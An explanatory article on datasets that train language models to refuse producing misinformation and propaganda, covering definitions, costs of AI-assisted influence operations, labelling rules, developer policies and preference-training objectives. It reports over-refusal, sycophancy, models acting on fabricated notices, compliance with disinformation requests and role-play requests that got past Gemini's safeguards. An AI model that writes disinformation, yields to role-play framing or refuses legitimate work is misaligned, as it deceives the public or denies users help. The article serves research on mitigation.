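# Mitigation datasets for reducing large-scale misinformation generated by language models

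## What these datasets are and what they are meant to prevent

A mitigation dataset is a collection of example requests and responses that developers use to train a language model not to produce one kind of harmful output. For misinformation, that output includes fake news stories, comments from invented citizens and health scares that someone asks the model to write. A language model is the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, and this training does not directly reward truth. Developers use the dataset afterwards, in post-training, which shapes how an already capable model responds to requests. The datasets can be small. Two that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 had 300 and 498 examples.

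A model trained on these datasets should stop helping people who want to deceive the public. It should still help journalists who cover the deception, campaigners with a strong but honest case, teachers who need an example for class and novelists whose villain runs a troll farm. Most of the difficulty is in doing both, since a model could easily prevent misuse alone by refusing every request.

### The vocabulary

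Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Someone who told friends in 2022 that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 was spreading misinformation, even if they believed it, because trials had already shown that it does not. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive people. One recent Russian example, listed in *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), is the invented story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought Hitler's former "Eagle's Nest" retreat.

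Propaganda is content meant to sway opinion through rhetorical techniques such as fear or loaded language, and its facts may be true. Quelle and colleagues describe Russian campaigns claiming that further support for Ukraine is futile. A fact-checker cannot mark this claim false because it is a prediction, and a skilled writer could support it with accurate casualty figures.

An influence operation, sometimes called an information operation, is a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway public opinion. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations by their covert or deceptive methods, whether or not the message is true. It gives the example of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts and used them in 2016 to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside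 an Islamic centre in Houston.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics to choose a definition of misinformation. Of these, 43% chose "false and misleading information" and another 30% chose the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added. Psychologists were more likely than political scientists to count propaganda as misinformation (72% versus 36%). The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* framework reserves "mis-information" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm.

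*Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (National Academies, 2025) leaves intent out of its definition of misinformation because intent belongs to the person, not the information, and is hard to establish once many people have passed a claim on. This reasoning applies especially to datasets for language models, because a model usually receives little more than the words of a request. Someone might request the same false paragraph about vaccines for trolling or for a media studies exercise, and the model has to respond without knowing which.

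The National Academies committee also tied its definition to the weight of evidence "at the time", because accepted science changes. For the same reason, some labels in a dataset that marks claims true or false will go out of date.

Coordination is even harder to detect from a single conversation. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the foreign version of the threat as an intentional, coordinated pattern of behaviour that may combine false content with fake accounts, forged letters and harassment of critics. A mitigation dataset acts only on the written part of this behaviour.

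### Three behaviours

People often say that a model "spreads misinformation" when they mean quite different things. One is an unintended factual mistake, which better knowledge would fix. For example, a model whose training ended before the pandemic will tend to make up something plausible when asked about COVID-19. Well-known tests such as TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, measure such mistakes.

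Another failure is accepting a falsehood that someone else supplies. Researchers call one form of this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user has said. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites a case in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446. The false material can also arrive in a document. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 fabricated notices about payments, passwords or changed schedules, and asked for a credibility rating from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked each model to act on the notice. Recognising that a notice was probably false did not reliably stop a model from acting on it. Among notices that a model had itself rated 3 or lower, it still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

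The remaining behaviour, writing false content because a user asked for it, matters most for large-scale misinformation. A model can do this without being mistaken about anything. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) asked ten early models for news articles supporting 20 false narratives, such as the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Human readers rated articles from seven of the models, and only Falcon's tended to argue against the narrative.

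Developers have since varied widely in how much they have done about this. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) put 90 requests for health disinformation to six chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT and Claude produced none. Gemini blocked all 30 direct requests but complied with all 30 that asked it to play a character. In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models for content promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. The share of responses that repeated the claim intact or made it worse ranged from 9% to 91% across models.

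Accepting a falsehood and writing one on request are sometimes hard to tell apart. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied requests such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". The two are the same drug, and the models matched such pairs of names almost perfectly when asked directly. Yet three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, complied with all 50 such requests. Either a confused patient or someone who wants a scare story might send such a request.

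The distinction still matters because a remedy for one behaviour may do nothing for another. Teaching a model more facts does not stop it from writing a lie when asked. Goldstein and colleagues add that a model that never made a false claim could still produce slanted or unfalsifiable text, and that a skilled user might persuade people more effectively with it than with a model that often made false claims.

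### What "large-scale" adds

Propaganda long predates language models, so the worry is about what changes when writing it costs almost nothing. Goldstein and colleagues, who worked at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote the early full account of this worry, drawing on a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021. They called their work speculative. Much of it has held up, though today's models can stay coherent over a long article, which the models they considered struggled to do.

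Their argument about cost is simple enough to write down. Suppose a propagandist pays writers an hourly wage *w*, and a writer produces *H* posts an hour. Then *n* posts cost *nw/H*. Now let a model draft the posts, and let a person who can check *R* drafts an hour throw out the bad ones. If a fraction *p* of the drafts is usable, the operation needs *n/p* drafts, and each costs *w/R* to check plus a small sum to generate. Ignoring that small sum, the model is cheaper whenever

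*R/H* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, using the model saves time as long as a person can read five posts faster than they can write one. As models improve, the share of usable drafts, *p*, rises towards 1 and this condition becomes easy to meet. An operator who tolerates occasional mistakes can skip the checking.

Cheap text makes it easier to post in volume, which used to risk exposure because networks of fake accounts often pasted the same words repeatedly. A model can phrase one message in many ways, which removes that clue and lets a small group look like many people. Investigators also caught some operators through a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical mistake. Quelle and colleagues note that current models write platform-ready content in dozens of languages at marginal cost.

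Language models could also make it easier to tailor propaganda to its readers. A website could always send different readers to different articles, but somebody had to write each one. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist with a model could have an original article for every combination of age, region and politics, or a chatbot that argues with each target individually. They left open whether the extra persuasion would justify the effort.

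A developer might care whether a model will write a single misleading post because someone who can get one can usually get ten thousand. More text does not necessarily deceive more people, since distribution and attention also limit how many people it reaches.

### A record and how training uses it

The table shows one record from an imaginary dataset. The town, the water plant and the claim are all made up.

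| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Write a Facebook post, as a local nurse, saying the new water plant in Marlow Bay has put forty children in hospital." |
| Label | Harmful: fabricated health claim, false identity |
| Basis for the label | The hospital and the health authority have no such cases on record |
| Target response | Declines to write the post, says that no record supports the claim, and offers to draft a letter asking the utility for its test results |
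| Rejected response | The alarming post, as ordered |
| Benign counterpart | "Write a Facebook post for our residents' group asking the Marlow Bay water plant to publish its test results." |
| Target for the counterpart | The post, complete and without a lecture |

The model is trained to produce the target response, which in this example combines a refusal with a correction and an offer of help. Other datasets train the model only to refuse, or to write a neutral article in place of a slanted one. The benign counterpart shares the harmful request's topic, platform and most of its vocabulary. Without it, a model could fit the training data perfectly by refusing any request that mentions a water plant.

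Developers can use such a record in several ways during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show the model the request and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each word of the target response more probable given the words before it. The model learns to imitate the target response but gets no direct information about what was wrong with the alternative.

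In preference optimisation, the developer pairs each target response with a rejected one, and training widens the gap between their probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, measures that gap against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from changing more than the examples require.

Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The model produces its own responses to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the grader rewards only safety, the model can score well by refusing every request. If it rewards pleasing the user, the result can be sycophancy, which *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes as a possible artefact of helpfulness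 taken to the extreme.

Two of the clearest examples of existing mitigation datasets deal more with models accepting falsehoods they are given than with models writing propaganda. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a clear rejection. On 100 requests about cancer drugs absent from the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100 and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. However, the fine-tuned models fulfilled only 15 and 12 of 20 legitimate requests, respectively.

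Kanaan and colleagues used a paired dataset of 249 false notices, with refusals as the targets, and 249 genuine notices, with the correct action as the target. They also trained control copies of their two models on the genuine notices alone, then tested all the models on 204 real-world attacks and 203 genuine requests.

| Model and training | Harmful actions carried out | Genuine requests handled correctly |
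|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no extra training | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, both kinds | 15.5% | 83.9% |

In the controls, examples of compliance alone made both models more compliant with attackers too, so the harmful half of the dataset contributed to the mitigation. Relative to the controls, the full dataset reduced legitimate use by about 3 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma.

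The gains also depended on the test's opening question about credibility. Without it, the fully trained models carried out 70.9% and 43.8% of the harmful actions. The harmful actions in this experiment were payments or calendar entries, so it did not test whether the same training would make a model less willing to write a false article.

### Four outcomes

A request is either harmful or legitimate, and the model either produces what the user asked for or does not. That gives four cases.

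| | Model produces what was asked | Model refuses or weakens the response |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Misuse succeeds | Misuse fails, at least with this model |
| **Legitimate request** | Useful help | Over-refusal |

The compliance rate is the share of a row's requests that fall in the left-hand column. A developer wants this rate to be low in the top row and high in the bottom row. The discrimination score is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

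Quelle and colleagues added 50 uncontroversial claims, such as the fact that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, to measure how often models comply with benign requests as well as harmful ones. The score is the benign compliance rate minus the harmful one, in percentage points. Mistral's Ministral 14B complied with 96% of the benign requests and 91% of the harmful ones, so it scored 5 and hardly distinguished them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61, with rates of 70% and 9%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 63, with 88% and 25%. These last two scores are nearly the same, but Kimi K3 complied with more requests of both kinds, which is a reason to report both rates along with the difference.

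Over-refusal includes weakened answers as well as outright refusals. Haiku lost many of its points on benign requests by appending unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge model (a language model that grades responses) counted as weakening the post.

The top row also has unclear cases. Modi and colleagues counted an output as safe if it included a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate. This is reasonable when the reader is a patient, but less so when the user is a propagandist, who can delete the disclaimer before posting.

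### Other defences

Training is one safeguard among several. Input classifiers screen a request before the model answers it, and output classifiers screen the answer. Retrieval has the model look up current sources before it responds, which helps more with accidental errors than with deliberate requests for falsehoods. Account monitoring lets a provider detect and cut off a customer who is generating thousands of near-identical comments. Usage restrictions limit who gets access, although Goldstein and colleagues warn that propagandists-for-hire can look like ordinary marketing firms. Other safeguards apply after the model generates content. Provenance standards attach a record of origin to content, social media platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a person, and media literacy campaigns try to make audiences harder to fool.

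Filters and monitoring run on the provider's computers, so they no longer apply once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. The effects of post-training, however, stay in the model until someone trains them away.

When a model is available only through a provider's website, an outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell whether it came from training or from a filter, as Quelle and colleagues concede about their own results. A low misuse rate for a commercial chatbot is therefore weak evidence that any particular dataset works. Testing a dataset's effect requires experiments that compare the same model with and without training on it.

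## Which requests count as misuse

Before training, someone has to label each request as harmful or legitimate. The model learns to separate requests the way the labels do, so no training method can make up for a bad labeling rule. The invented post about forty children in hospital is easy to label, but many real requests are harder.

Labellers could plausibly use any of three rules to decide whether a request is harmful. Under a falsity rule, a request is harmful if it asks the model to promote a false claim. Under an intent rule, it is harmful if the person asking means to deceive someone. Under a campaign rule, it is harmful if the text will serve a covert, coordinated effort to sway opinion. These rules roughly follow the definitions of misinformation, disinformation and influence operations. They are hard to apply because a labeller has only a few lines of text from a stranger.

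### What each rule requires the labeller to know

The falsity rule is the easiest to apply consistently, because two labellers who know nothing about the user can look up the same record and reach the same answer. But a lot of manipulation contains no false claim to look up. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank. The operators hid their Russian origins, filled a website with copied and misattributed academic work, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Such an index is largely opinion, so the falsity rule would not flag a request for a post praising it, even though the operators were deceiving readers about who was speaking. The rule also flags plenty of innocent writing, since most satire and fiction is false.

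The intent rule is closer to how people normally assign blame. It allows the novelist's request and blocks the propagandist's, but only if the labeller knows which is which, and usually the labeller does not. None of the prompts that Quelle and colleagues wrote to imitate propagandists mentions disinformation or the origin of the claim, so a labeller who saw only the prompts would find no sign of bad intent.

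A user's stated purpose helps little in deciding whether a request is misuse, because anyone can invent one. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring the persuasion to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as its target. The document's section on illicit behaviour tells models to refuse when a user reveals a bad purpose, to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A dataset that followed this advice would mostly stop people who reveal a bad purpose.

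The campaign rule covers slanted opinions, true claims and false identities, which professional operators use heavily. But the evidence that a request belongs to a campaign is mostly outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity seldom stays on one platform and typically combines AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A single request from the middle of a campaign can look like routine marketing. The Model Spec says that some abuse, such as spam, depends on how people use text after the model writes it, and leaves such abuse mainly to OpenAI's other systems.

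Tests can include some of the evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a user works step by step through an influence operation, using tactics such as fake personas. The company's models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time, respectively. Developers could build training examples in the same way, though these would only represent campaigns that are recognizable from a single conversation.

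### Eight hard cases

The table applies the rules to eight requests, assuming the labeller knows the truth about each requester. The last column is a judgement, and reasonable people would disagree with some of it.

| Request | Is the claim false? | Does the requester mean to deceive? | Is there a covert campaign? | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A satirical story in which a real minister abolishes Mondays | Yes | No | No | Legitimate |
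| A fake news report for a chapter of a novel | Yes | No | No | Legitimate, with care over real names |
| A misleading post for a media-literacy class to take apart | Yes | No | No | Legitimate |
| Five hundred fake articles to train a detector | Yes | No | No, but it looks like one | Disputed |
| An op-ed against a new road, with true facts all on one side | No | No | No | Legitimate |
| A leaflet for a council candidate | No | No | No, the campaign is open | Legitimate |
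| A post saying that soldiers shot prisoners in a named village yesterday | Nobody knows yet | Unknown | Possibly | Legitimate if the post presents it as an unconfirmed report |
| A post about a real scandal that a state network is also promoting | No | No | Yes, but the requester is not part of it | Legitimate |

Unlike the falsity rule, the intent rule gives the right answer for the satirist, the novelist and the teacher, but only because the table lists everyone's intent. A propagandist can claim to be writing a novel, and role-play requests of that sort got past Gemini every time in tests by Modi and colleagues.

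A more practical approach is to ask how a stranger would understand the text if someone copied it out of the chat and posted it. A report of a coup in an invented republic will not cause panic, but a realistic news agency report of a run on a real bank could do harm, even if the request says that a character in a story reads it. The same question helps separate satire that readers will recognise from a hoax that its author calls satire.

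A teacher who needs an example for class can often use a famous hoax, which would be of almost no use to a propagandist, though a new one might be. Similarly, the Model Spec lets a model quote extremist propaganda for teaching if it identifies the quotation and explains the harm, but not reproduce it without context. For a similar reason, OpenAI lets models translate or summarise restricted material that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it. That reasoning seems weaker for influence operations, where translating one false article into a dozen languages is a good part of the work.

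The detector request is the hardest of the eight to classify. A researcher training a program to recognise machine-written fakes needs fluent, varied text in bulk with no disclaimer, and so does a propagandist. No wording reliably distinguishes the two requests. People who build mitigation datasets face the same problem, because preference optimisation needs a rejected response, which in this field is often the propaganda. It is probably sensible to label such requests harmful in general-purpose models and give researchers access some other way.

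A labeller who marked the claim about the village "false" would be asserting something nobody knows. The target response can solve most of this problem by saying who made the allegation and that no one has confirmed it, as a careful reporter would.

The true scandal shows how the campaign rule can go wrong if labellers judge a claim by its origin alone. Any government could then make requests to state a fact count as misuse by broadcasting that fact. Quelle and colleagues avoid this by excluding state-media claims that a fact-check finds to be true. This lets propagandists use facts selectively, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

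### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on political content, and neither company relies on falsity alone.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root-level rule, so no user or business customer can switch it off. Whether a request breaks the rule depends mainly on the audience. The model may write a persuasive speech for Candidate X if the speech addresses voters in general. Even if every fact is true, it should refuse to write posts that use economic anxiety to stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain, or a letter urging 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

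An untargeted political lie, however, does not obviously break the targeting rule. The Spec does not list misinformation as a separate kind of restricted content, although OpenAI said in February 2025 that the document should cover every reason for its models to refuse. One of the Spec's broader commitments, against "targeted or scaled" manipulation, might apply to lies produced in bulk. In practice, ChatGPT refuses more than the targeting rule requires. For example, it refused to write any of the health disinformation that Modi and colleagues requested.

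Some restrictions are in other documents. OpenAI's usage policies, which bind customers, prohibit political campaigning and political messaging at scale, so a campaign could violate them by using a speech that the model was right to write. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now handle persuasion through usage restrictions or treat it as a matter for regulators.

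OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions do not address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five organising values is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

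The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the high-level prohibitions unchanged and the documents similar in practice, so the rule on targeting has probably survived in some form. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and are of little help with difficult cases. A mitigation dataset could easily have the same problem.

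Anthropic's election rules are mostly about deception. According to its April 2026 update, customers may not use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political discourse or spread misleading information about voting. The rules also prohibit voter fraud and interference with voting systems. The company tests its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content.

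Less than two years earlier, campaign content counted as misuse. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes a policy that prohibited promoting candidates or parties and soliciting votes, and reports that most of the election-related violations Anthropic found were political campaigning. A model trained on labels from 2024 would therefore refuse requests that the 2026 test counts as legitimate. The same leaflets got a new label because the policy changed, which fact-checking them could not have predicted. Developers who reuse an old dataset need to know which policy its labellers followed.

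OpenAI's 2025 rule appears to forbid an honest letter to retired teachers in Ohio arguing for a tax cut, because of its audience. Nothing in Anthropic's 2026 summary forbids it, though the company had added voter targeting to its restrictions in May 2024. Two labellers could therefore follow these documents faithfully and disagree about the letter.

Published rules describe what a developer wants, but models don't fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, using models as judges to score how well each one followed its developer's rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

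### Categories in older safety datasets

General safety datasets from 2023 and 2024 also had to decide which requests to count as misuse, and mostly used broad categories. Later work borrowed from these datasets.

Do-Not-Answer (2023) is a set of 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. It classifies false or misleading information, including bad medical and legal advice, as "misinformation harms" and help with disinformation campaigns as "malicious uses". This division is sensible because it separates a model's mistakes from a user's misuse.

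BeaverTails (2023) sorted question-and-answer pairs into 14 kinds of harm. One covers misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, and another covers controversial topics and politics. An invented story about a foreign army fits the misinformation category badly and fits the politics category only because of its subject. Listing politics as a kind of harm also risks teaching a model not to help a council candidate write a leaflet.

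HarmBench (2024), which researchers use to test whether attackers can make a model produce harmful output, puts misinformation and disinformation in one category. Its requests include ones for persuasive articles that deny well-documented historical events. Developers can use these requests to catch a model with no safeguards, but will learn little from them about the cases in the table above.

Longer lists of categories still leave gaps. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an article claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. The request fits no category in Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta.

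### Where the false claims come from

A dataset that uses the falsity rule needs false claims. Its builders can take them from fact-checkers, collect them from state media or generate them with a model.

Fact-checkers provide the best evidence, because a named person has looked into the claim and published the reasons. But they work slowly and start only after a claim has spread, so by the time it reaches a training set, the people who invented it may have moved on to other claims. They also concentrate on prominent people and viral posts, and some languages have very few fact-checkers.

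Dataset builders can also introduce mistakes when they turn a fact-check into a request. Khan and colleagues started with the claim that Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, "says that tariffs are a tax cut for the American people", and asked models to write an article about her saying it. Leavitt did say this at a briefing in March 2025. Her claim about tariffs was wrong, but an article reporting that she made it would be accurate, and refusing to write it would deny a journalist legitimate help.

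Templates carry a similar risk. Another of their prompts requests an article about two cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, with the country left blank. The story is true if the country is Ghana, which reported two cases in July 2022. Filling one template with many countries is an easy way to get a large dataset, but each filled-in claim needs its own check.

Monitoring state media is much faster. Quelle and colleagues collect roughly a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and can test models on claims that are only days old. But a claim that appears in state media is not necessarily false. Someone still has to check it, and there may be nothing to check a new claim against, so their automated fact-checks include an "unverifiable" label. A dataset from these sources also doesn't cover domestic politicians, private scammers or governments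 that nobody monitors.

Models can invent claims in any quantity, on any topic and in any language, but no one has shown these claims to be false. The model may produce an accusation too vague to disprove, or describe something that really happened. Builders can reduce this problem by making the claim specific and the setting fictional, as with the Marlow Bay water plant, but a model trained on these examples might learn only to be cautious about unfamiliar places.

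### Who decides what is false

Some people object to building these datasets at all because they consider labelling claims true or false to be political. Somebody chooses the claims and the fact-checkers, and the result goes into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Readers can't see these choices the way they can see a newspaper's editorial line, because the product shows them only a refusal.

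Good examples support the objection. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts saying that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A dataset from that March might have trained a model to refuse to write an op-ed on a question that was still open, and the model would have kept refusing after Facebook changed its policy.

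Governments can use the same methods. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts based on claims that were critical of China but factually grounded. For all but one of the Chinese-developed models, compliance was 55 to 78 points lower than for matched benign claims. Whether training or a filter was responsible, a mitigation dataset would produce the same behaviour if its labellers marked criticism of the government as false.

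The usual reply is that a dataset does not need to take a position on every claim. Its builders can restrict it to thoroughly debunked claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips or that the Bucha massacre was staged, where investigators with different loyalties have reached the same conclusion from public evidence. They can leave out the origin of COVID-19, or include it as a benign counterpart that the model should discuss freely. This seems right as far as it goes, since disagreement about hard cases is a poor reason to help someone deny the Bucha killings.

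Counting only debunked claims as misuse leaves out a great deal. A new hoax does much of its damage before anyone has debunked it, and predictions, selective facts and claims from a battlefield may never qualify. The falsehoods that remain are also the ones that current models are most likely to recognise already, and that a propagandist could copy from the internet without help. Such a dataset is mainly useful if a model that learns to refuse requests for old hoaxes also refuses requests for new ones, which only an experiment can establish.

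Labellers can avoid part of the dispute by checking whether a request fabricates a source rather than whether its conclusion is false. A post written "as a local nurse" by someone who is not a nurse deceives its readers even if its claims about the water plant are true. So does an invented quotation from a real official, or a think tank that hides who runs it. People who disagree about vaccines can usually agree that inventing a nurse is wrong. This approach would cover much of the Burke Institute's activity without requiring labellers to rule on Russian sovereignty. It would not stop someone from spreading an old lie under their own name, and labellers would still need to make exceptions for novelists.

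## Training on pairs of neutral and propagandistic articles

A dataset can also target the way an article argues, regardless of who is speaking or whether its claims are true. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) used 1,000 pairs of neutral and propagandistic articles, each pair about the same piece of news, to train a model to write neutral news articles when a user asks for propaganda. With the most effective method, the share of the model's articles that a detector classed as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%. How meaningful this drop is depends largely on what the detector measures.

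### An ancestor with 80 examples

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), two OpenAI researchers, had already shown in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a very small dataset can change how a large model writes. They first wrote a position for each of eight sensitive topics, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers. On politics, the model should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake, and should oppose interference with democratic processes. On health, it should oppose presenting unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment.

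A professional writer then answered the questions in line with these positions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing, and ten covered topics on which the model had done badly. To test whether good prose alone made the difference, Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the positions, without knowing which model had written it. The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher than the originals, and the largest models improved most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training set, so the models had learned more than the particular answers in it. On 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic, the largest model stayed within 3% of its original accuracy. OpenAI announced the work in *Improving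 language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) and invited customers to try the technique, which it called nascent.

The PALMS dataset had no examples of the writing to avoid, and its main tests used questions rather than requests for misleading articles. Jose and colleagues supplied both the examples and the requests.

### Building the pairs

Jose and colleagues took their articles from QProp, a public collection of news stories. QProp's creators had labelled each story by its outlet, so everything on a propaganda site counted as propaganda. Such sites carry ordinary news too, so Jose and colleagues relabelled the stories with a detector they had built from 844 articles. They took 553 propaganda articles and 447 others, and had a small OpenAI model reduce each to a one-sentence thesis. Many of the theses are unremarkable, such as the claim that Bahrain is ready to welcome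 more Filipino workers.

Llama 3.1, an openly downloadable model from Meta, then wrote the missing half of each pair. It wrote a neutral article on the same thesis if the original was propaganda, and a propagandistic one if the original was ordinary news. The propaganda prompt called for turning the thesis into an extreme position and arguing for it in a "passionate and urgent tone", using only facts that helped the argument. The neutral prompt called for presenting all viewpoints evenly and attributing claims only to credible sources. In every pair, the neutral article is the preferred response and the propagandistic one the rejected response.

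Here is an invented pair, with only the opening of each article.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Thesis | Marlow Bay Council will charge £4 a day for seafront parking from April to pay for flood defences. |
| Request | "Write a news article on this thesis that makes readers furious with the council." |
| Rejected article | "The parking bandits are coming for your seafront. From April they will bleed £4 a day from every family that visits the beach our grandparents fought to keep. Let this pass, and the town will be dead by autumn." |
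| Preferred article | "Marlow Bay Council will charge £4 a day for seafront parking from April. The council says the money will pay for flood defences. Some traders expect to lose customers and want the first hour to be free." |

Both articles state the charge correctly. The rejected one adds name-calling ("parking bandits"), loaded language ("bleed"), flag-waving, which is an appeal to group pride ("our grandparents fought to keep"), and an appeal to fear. The preferred one is also flawed, because it includes traders who are not in the thesis. A model that has to present every side of a story from one sentence will probably make up some of them.

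Building pairs in both directions was a good idea. Llama wrote 553 of the preferred articles and 447 of the rejected ones, so authorship is a poor guide to which articles are preferred. If Llama had written all the neutral articles and people had written all the propaganda, training might simply have taught the model to prefer machine-written prose.

The two articles in a pair still differ in more than tone, because Llama wrote its article from the thesis alone, without the original's details. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) proposes creating closer pairs by having a model revise the worse response as little as possible to make the better one. For the parking story, that would mean editing out only the abuse.

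### Three training objectives

Jose and colleagues compared three ways of training on these pairs, each of which adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. *P*(*N*) is the probability that the model, given the request, produces the neutral article *N*, and *P*(*R*) is the probability that it produces the rejected article *R*. Each is the product of the probabilities of the article's successive words or word fragments.

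Supervised fine-tuning uses only the neutral article:

SFT loss = −log *P*(*N*)

The loss falls as the neutral article becomes more probable. The rejected article does not appear in the formula, so training does not directly lower its probability. That probability may even rise, because two news stories about the same parking charge have a lot in common. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a small model on preferred responses alone made the rejected responses more probable too.

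Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses both articles and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Let *P*₀ be the reference model's probability, and let the gain of an article be log(*P*/*P*₀), which measures how much more probable the article has become since training began. Then

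DPO loss = −log σ(β × (gain of *N* − gain of *R*))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Training raises the neutral article's probability relative to the propagandistic one, and the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two articles' gains, so it can fall even when training makes the model less likely to write the neutral article. With β = 0.1, if the neutral article gains 10 and the rejected article loses 20, the gap is 30 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. If the neutral article loses 10 and the rejected one loses 40, the gap and the loss are the same, but the probability lost by both articles has gone to other text that the dataset doesn't cover.

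Razin, Malladi and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that this happens often, especially when the model represents the two responses similarly. In one case they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs of articles on the same thesis might carry this risk, and minimally edited pairs might carry more. Jose and colleagues do not report the probabilities that would show whether this happened in their training.

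Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues, keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty:

ORPO loss = −log *P*(*N*) + λ × log(1 + odds of *R* / odds of *N*)

The odds of an article are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the geometric mean of its per-word probabilities, which reduces the effect of length. The weight of the penalty is λ. Suppose *p* starts at 0.20 for the neutral article and 0.25 for the propagandistic one. The odds are then 0.25 and 0.33, and the penalty before weighting is 0.85. If training moves *p* to 0.40 for the neutral article and 0.10 for the propagandistic one, the penalty falls to 0.15. ORPO doesn't need a reference model. It also makes it harder to reduce the loss by making both articles less probable, because the SFT part of the loss would rise.

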